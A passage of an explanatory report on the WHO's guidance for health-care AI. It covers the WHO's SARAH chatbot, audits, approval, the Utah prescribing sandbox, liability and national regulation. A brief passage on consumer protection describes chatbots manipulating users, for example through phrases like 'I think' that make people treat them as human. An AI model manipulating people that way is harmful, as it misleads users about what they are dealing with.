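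More serious problems arose when users needed urgent help. In Politico's *The WHO's broken bot* (2024), SARAH offered a list of local doctors to reporters who described chest pain, but then gave more advice about tobacco and never provided the list. It tended to answer questions about suicide with the number of an American crisis line, which is of little use outside the United States. By early 2025, when van Kolfschooten and colleagues tested it, SARAH advised suicidal users to seek clinical help but gave no specific contacts.

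SARAH did better on its core subject. Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, asked three chatbots 12 common questions about quitting smoking and checked the answers against nine items taken from US guidelines and counselling practice. SARAH met 72.2% of the items, compared with 50% for a specialized chatbot built by the researchers and 47.8% for a basic version of GPT-4. Three of the nine items concerned clear, empathetic or engaging language, so SARAH's lead may partly reflect how it phrased its answers. Across the three chatbots, 22% of answers contained some misinformation, such as recommending hypnosis. SARAH was less convincing at correcting other people's errors. In a test described in the review *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Germani and colleagues gave it ten statements containing health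 misinformation, and some of its replies changed the subject or offered no relevant evidence.

The WHO warned on its website that answers from its chatbot, SARAH, "may not always be accurate", and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quoted a further notice that the WHO "takes no responsibility" for what the chatbot generated. The notice partly met the duty to warn, but it is hard to reconcile with the WHO's view that a deployer is accountable if it knows of a risk and offers the product anyway. Users could fill in a general survey, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues found no clear way to report harmful content and no evidence of active monitoring. Users also had to read three privacy policies, from the WHO, Soul Machines and OpenAI, to find out what happened to their data. None clearly described how data moved between the organizations, even though SARAH could use the camera to read facial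 expressions.

The WHO largely followed its own advice on access. People could use SARAH in eight languages at any hour without installing an app. But its first answers often assumed a user from a rich country, and focus group participants in Rotterdam thought that elderly and disabled people might struggle with the interface.

The Dutch advocacy group Health Action International asked the WHO to take SARAH down. Alain Labrique, the WHO's director of digital health, told Politico that the WHO welcomed all feedback, which could help improve the tool. He had also said such technologies could not replace a professional. SARAH was still running a year after the complaints, and more than 40,000 people had used it by the time Abroms and colleagues wrote. That is a lot of use for a prototype, even though it is reasonable for a prototype to have faults and the WHO invited researchers to study this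 one. The WHO now describes SARAH on its *S.A.R.A.H* page as a research prototype that is "not currently in active public deployment", without giving a reason or a date for the withdrawal.

### Training, public engagement and purchasing

The WHO does not expect companies to teach health workers how to use LMMs, because companies lack the interest and expertise. It says health ministries and universities should provide the training, which should cover how models reach decisions, concerns about appropriate use, automation bias, talking to patients about LMMs, and cybersecurity. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice, which suggests that training should also include practice in deciding when to accept a model's advice and when to reject it.

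Governments should also help health professionals and patients take part in human oversight colleges to check that tools for clinical decisions are used appropriately and respect patients' rights. Governments, health services, researchers and funders should ask the public which uses are acceptable and how people feel about sharing data, and should improve public understanding of AI.

The guidance asks governments that supply LMMs through their health systems to use their purchasing power to encourage good practice, including transparency. This may be the most practical recommendation for a country with no AI law and an overstretched regulator. A ministry can refuse to buy a message-drafting tool until the seller discloses its training data and error rates, and the contract can require support for local languages. A small country may have too little purchasing power to insist on these terms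 by itself. The WHO also warns against buying an LMM at the expense of cheaper measures that are known to work.

### International rules

The WHO asks governments to support the joint development of international rules for AI. It fears that without such rules there will be a "race to the bottom", in which companies neglect safety to be first to market and governments weaken their rules to gain an advantage. It insists that rich countries must not write the rules alone or mainly with the largest technology companies. Otherwise, most of humanity would have no say, and products that are ineffective or dangerous in poorer countries might still meet the standards. Testing a model only on American patients, for example, would not show how it performs in a rural clinic in Malawi.

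The WHO describes several possible forms of international governance without choosing between them. One is a publicly funded research agency modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Another is a regulatory framework similar to nuclear arms treaties. A third is "networked multilateralism", in which UN agencies would work with development banks, regional bodies, companies and civil society.

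The closest thing to this in health is the Global Initiative on AI for Health. The WHO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched it in July 2023 to continue the work of a group set up in 2018, according to WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health*. The ITU reported that the three agencies had not yet signed a formal agreement after the first meeting, in Riyadh in late 2023. The steering committee did not meet until September 2024. By the initiative's second meeting, in Singapore in March 2025, it had working groups on data, evaluation, regulation and intellectual property, according to the agenda for ITU's *Meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)*.

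The initiative has since published a brief on AI in traditional medicine, which calls for respect for Indigenous peoples' control over their data, according to Nutrition Insight's *AI for Good Global Summit*. The three agencies have also written guidelines to help health technology developers deal with patents, data and regulators, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. In 2026 they issued a worldwide call for case studies before the third meeting, in Hangzhou in September. More than 700 people from 41 countries attended, according to WebWire's *Advancing AI for health*.

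That is about a fifth of the WHO's member states, and attendance alone does not give a country influence over the outcome. The initiative gives poorer countries a forum that neither rich governments nor technology companies run. But its publications, like the guidance, are only advice, and it cannot stop a company from selling an unsafe model.

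## How models would be approved, audited and held to account

The remaining 15 recommendations, one for developers and 14 for governments, cover the checks on a model and what happens when it harms someone. None sets a pass mark, so much depends on the regulator. The first check on the tool that drafts replies to patients would come before the technology company had trained its model.

### Before training

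The WHO wants developers to complete a data protection impact assessment, a study of how their use of personal data might affect people's rights, before they process any data. It took the idea from the General Data Protection Regulation. A developer would have to ask, for example, whether the web pages it collects contain medical details about identifiable people, and whether the model might repeat them. The WHO suggests the study could also cover bias and accuracy.

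The weakness is that the company assesses itself. The recommendation does not require it to publish the result, and checking a very large data set is slow and expensive, so a company in a hurry has an incentive to check it superficially.

The WHO also says regulators should set legal obligations and incentives, such as pre-certification programmes, that push developers to look for ethical risks like bias and loss of autonomy during design. It does not explain what a certificate would entitle a company to do. If a certificate excused the company from part of a later review, a lax programme could do more harm than having none.

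The WHO says governments should then introduce audits of the early stages of development. It mentions one way of organizing them, with separate audits of the company, the model and the products built on it.

### The three audits

Mökander and colleagues (2023) made that proposal in *Auditing large language models*, arguing that no single audit can cover a general-purpose model. Testing the drafting tool would reveal little about how the technology company obtained its training data, and testing the underlying model would not reveal how a hospital will use it.

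| Audit | What the auditors examine | Access they need | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (the company) | Procedures, incentives, risk management and who is responsible for what | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data | Directors in full; regulators and companies that build on the model in part |
| Model | Performance, robustness, leaks of training data, truthfulness | The model and its training data | The developer and companies that build on the model |
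| Application (the product) | Whether its purpose is lawful and suits the model; its effects on users | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | The public, at least in summary |

Each audit's findings are used in the others. The model audit might find that the model often invents drug doses. The auditors of the drafting tool would then check whether the software firm had addressed this, and any errors they found in use would be reported to the technology company. A later governance audit would check whether the company had acted on them. During early development only the governance and model audits apply, because there is no product yet.

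Mökander and colleagues acknowledged that auditors lack good measures of qualities such as truthfulness. One test they discuss has 817 questions in 38 fields, including health care, but a high score would not show that a model can write a safe reply about insulin. Companies may also train their models for a test once they know auditors use it, which makes the score less meaningful.

Choosing the auditor is harder still. Internal auditors may collude with their employer, while outsiders can't see enough unless the company cooperates. Mökander and colleagues therefore wanted independent auditors who work closely with the developer, but admitted that people could reasonably doubt their independence. They left open who should do the work, though they suggested that existing medical device regulators could take on the product audits. The WHO adds that someone should assess the quality of the audits,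 but doesn't say who.

### Review before use

The WHO recommends that governments assign an existing or new agency to assess and approve LMMs and applications for health care, but only "as resources permit". This qualification makes the recommendation realistic for overstretched regulators, but it also lets the countries with the weakest protection follow the guidance without reviewing anything.

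The agency needs information that only the companies have. The WHO lists the source code, the data inputs, the model's weights (its parameters) and the analytical approach. Governments could also ask for the results of internal tests and for the carbon and water footprints. For the drafting tool, the test results would probably be the most useful. A small agency can understand a finding that, for example, 3% of drafts contained a dangerous omission, but it would need specialists and computers to make use of billions of weights. The WHO's earlier guidance also told regulators to take account of proprietary rights, which gives companies grounds for withholding some of this information.

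The strictness of the review may depend on whether the tool counts as a medical device. The WHO quotes a regulator who thought a general-purpose model would probably not count if its developer made no medical claims, but a model adapted for a medical purpose probably would. On that view, device law could apply to the software firm's tool but not to the technology company's model. The firm might still avoid device law by marketing its tool as office software that saves typing.

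If device law does apply, the developer, the provider or both must prove that the device "performs as marketed" and meets national requirements. This is weaker than the WHO's 2021 advice, quoted a few pages earlier, that regulators should require "sound evidence obtained from prospective testing in randomized trials". The 2024 list leaves out the call for trials. A firm that advertises faster replies from the drafting tool has to show that replies are faster, and could do so even if patients with urgent symptoms waited longer for help. A trial would be more likely to reveal that delay, and the Kenyan study of AI Consult shows that a trial is feasible in ordinary clinics.

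Developers and providers should also assess the system's impact on ethics, human rights, safety and data protection throughout its life. An independent third party should audit these assessments before and after the product is introduced, and the public should be able to read them. An assessment of the drafting tool would cover, among other things, how much of the record it sends to the model, whether it serves some patients worse than others, and whether doctors really read the drafts. The more the software firm changes the model, the more of this work it should do.

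These assessments are the broadest check in the guidance, but they could easily become a formality. The WHO warns that they may lack rigour, especially when the third parties conducting them also sell tools or services. It does not say that a bad assessment should block a sale. Publishing the assessments helps because patients' groups and researchers can object, but the companies may remove proprietary or sensitive details first.

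Some products will never reach a device regulator because their makers call them wellness apps, and consumer protection law may be the only check on them. The WHO wants governments to use this law against manipulation and other harm, and suggests that it could stop chatbots from using phrases such as "I think", which lead people to treat them as human. Enforcement usually follows a complaint, but people may not realize that a chatbot has manipulated them.

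### Rights, risk and the largest models

The WHO had to decide whether every health tool should face these checks or only the dangerous ones. Under a risk-based approach, which the European Union chose for its AI Act, a company must prove more if its tool could do more harm. The WHO's examples of higher-risk uses include writing a prescription and advising a person with severe depression. Under a rights-based approach, every tool must respect people's dignity, autonomy and privacy, however small the risk or large the benefit.

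The argument for grading models by risk is mostly practical. An agency with ten reviewers cannot examine every scheduling assistant, and it would neglect the dangerous products if it tried. However, regulators have to guess the risk in advance. They might class a drafting tool as clerical and exempt it, although it reads confidential records and may advise someone with chest pain. The WHO also feared that governments would treat a risk-based law as sufficient and drop the rights-based checks.

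The guidance recommends that all health LMMs meet human rights standards "irrespective of the risk or benefit", but accepts that governments may choose a risk-based framework. These positions are compatible if every product must meet human rights standards and risk determines how much further evidence a company must supply. The WHO comes close to this position but doesn't state it explicitly.

The WHO also declined to recommend whether regulators should assess all foundation models regardless of their use, or only the largest. The experts worried that rules for every model could "freeze in place" the dominance of the biggest companies, since perhaps nobody else could afford to comply. The WHO does want both the developer and the provider to meet the requirements for health care if the developer agrees to a health product, as in the drafting example. But it leaves open whether regulators should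 assess a general model that nobody has adapted for medicine, even though doctors and patients may consult such a model every day.

The AI Act sets two levels of duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This threshold spares small developers the most expensive duties, but computing power is a poor guide to medical risk because small models can also give dangerous advice.

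### Experimental use and the Utah pilot

The WHO says governments should forbid hospitals from trying tools that support clinical decisions without regulatory approval, except in an authorized clinical trial. The ban would apply even if the tool displayed a disclaimer. The WHO does not say whether a draft reply counts as support for a clinical decision, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered the American pilots of tools that draft replies.

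The guidance allows one exception, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests an unapproved product on real patients under supervision. The WHO thought sandboxes might suit only countries that already regulate new health products and protect data. This condition appears in the text but not in the recommendation itself, so a government that reads only the recommendations could miss it.

Utah has taken this idea further than the WHO does in its brief description. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board considered itself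 best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state replied that the system was operating safely and declined to suspend it.

A second start-up, Nolla Health, began prescribing for mild to moderate acne on 5 October. Patients pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI maps the skin and chooses a topical treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser instead put the second stage at about the next 500 patients.

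Nolla's system may not be an LMM. The company describes AI skin scans, and in a 2025 press release it contrasted its approach with that of start-ups "plugging language models into existing systems", but this is advertising and does not rule out a language model somewhere in the product. The pilot is therefore a useful example of a sandbox, but not evidence about how well LMMs prescribe.

Utah's sandbox agreement with Nolla has much of what the WHO asked for. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and it may share data with outside auditors vetted by the state. The state also seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions*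 describes a review by independent clinicians and then by a working group of the medical board.

The pilot will provide limited evidence. Nolla reports monthly on how many patients it has treated and the outcomes it has observed, according to KSL, but these reports will not show how the same patients would have fared with a dermatologist. The first stage is also short. If the AI makes a particular serious mistake in one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that the mistake will not occur in the first 100 patients. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps with common errors. This is probably an acceptable way to learn when the treatment is an acne cream, but it would be much harder to defend for insulin.

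### After release

Regulators approve a product based on how it behaved before it was sold. The technology company may later update the model behind the drafting tool, and doctors may stop reading the drafts carefully. The WHO therefore wants governments to require independent audits and impact assessments, including for data protection and human rights, once an LMM has been released and is used on a large scale. The auditors should publish their findings and break down the results by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

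Reporting results separately for each group matters because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. Publishing the results can also lead companies to fix problems quickly. Mökander and colleagues cite a study that found commercial software for classifying gender in photographs was less accurate for women with darker skin. The companies improved the software soon after the findings came out, which suggests that they could have done so earlier.

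An auditor of the drafting tool may find that the hospital does not record disability, or that it has too few patients in some groups for a reliable comparison. Auditors could pool data from many hospitals, but only if the hospitals keep compatible records. The WHO does not define "large scale", so a company could argue that its product had not reached that scale. A yearly audit can also miss a fault that an update introduces a week later, which is why Mökander and colleagues wanted continuous monitoring of products.

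Two further recommendations fill part of this gap. Governments should require disclosures after a model is sold, and these could include technical documentation, so that hospitals learn of updates before they affect patients. Governments "could" also hold developers and providers responsible for false or toxic output that neither tried to correct or avoid. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already forbade "false and harmful" information. A rule like this is easier to apply to reported errors than to unnoticed ones.

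### Liability

If the drafting tool leaves out advice to call an ambulance, the doctor approves the reply and the patient is seriously harmed, the hospital may blame the software firm, which may blame the technology company's training data. Both companies may argue that a regulator's approval of the product frees them from liability. The WHO's only recommendation on liability is that the patient should be able to claim compensation however hard it is to assign blame. It discusses three ways to achieve this but does not choose between them.

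The first is a presumption of causality, which the WHO took from the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. The patient would have to show that a company had breached a relevant duty, for example by concealing the tool's known error rate, and that the AI's performance had probably contributed to the harm. The court could then presume that the breach caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise. The patient would not have to explain how the model works, but would still have to discover the breach.

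Under strict liability, the companies and the hospital would have to pay for harm from an error even if they had been careful, so patients would not need to prove fault. That gives the companies and the hospital a strong reason to test the tool properly. It may also discourage them from offering useful tools, a risk the WHO acknowledges. Neither approach helps patients who never learn that a model was involved, which could easily happen with the drafting tool.

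A no-fault fund would pay injured patients without establishing who was to blame, as some countries do for rare injuries from vaccines. It suits cases where a model has changed in ways nobody fully controls. But the fund must be financed, and if companies contribute the same amount whatever their safety record, it gives them little reason to improve.

Tracing fault is becoming harder as hospitals move from single models to systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles and found that one agent's error can spread through the others until nobody can attribute the harm to a single component. The remedies it collected include tamper-proof logs. That difficulty in attributing harm strengthens the case for rules that do not depend on identifying who was at fault, but many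 countries still rely on fault. In China, for example, a patient generally has to establish medical fault, such as a failure to inform, according to *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026). The paper proposes four levels of liability that depend on how much the AI decides for itself.

The directive that the WHO relied on never became law. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, keeps part of the idea. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some difficult cases. It would help a patient sue the software firm, but a claim against the hospital would still depend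 on national law.

### How far governments have acted

Europe has the most extensive rules, but some of the most important for health are not yet in force. The AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance in January 2026, so that more decision-support software and wellness products fall outside device review. The WHO had wanted closer attention to products that are not clearly either clinical or wellness products.

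The use of AI in health has outpaced policy. In July 2026 Hans Kluge, the WHO's regional director for Europe, said that only 8% of countries in the region had an AI strategy specifically for health. *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nearly two-thirds were already using AI in diagnostics and half had introduced chatbots for patients. The figures come from a WHO survey, published in November 2025, that 50 of the region's 53 member states answered. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health. A country without a health strategy may still have general AI or device laws, so the 8% figure overstates the lack of regulation. The lack of liability standards is more worrying, because patients need that protection when other checks have failed.

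Governments that have acted show little sign of having followed the guidance. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a month before the WHO published the guidance, and the WHO had borrowed from European proposals. Utah based its sandbox on state law. The UN Innovation Network's summary and several journal articles cite the guidance, but they are non-binding commentary.
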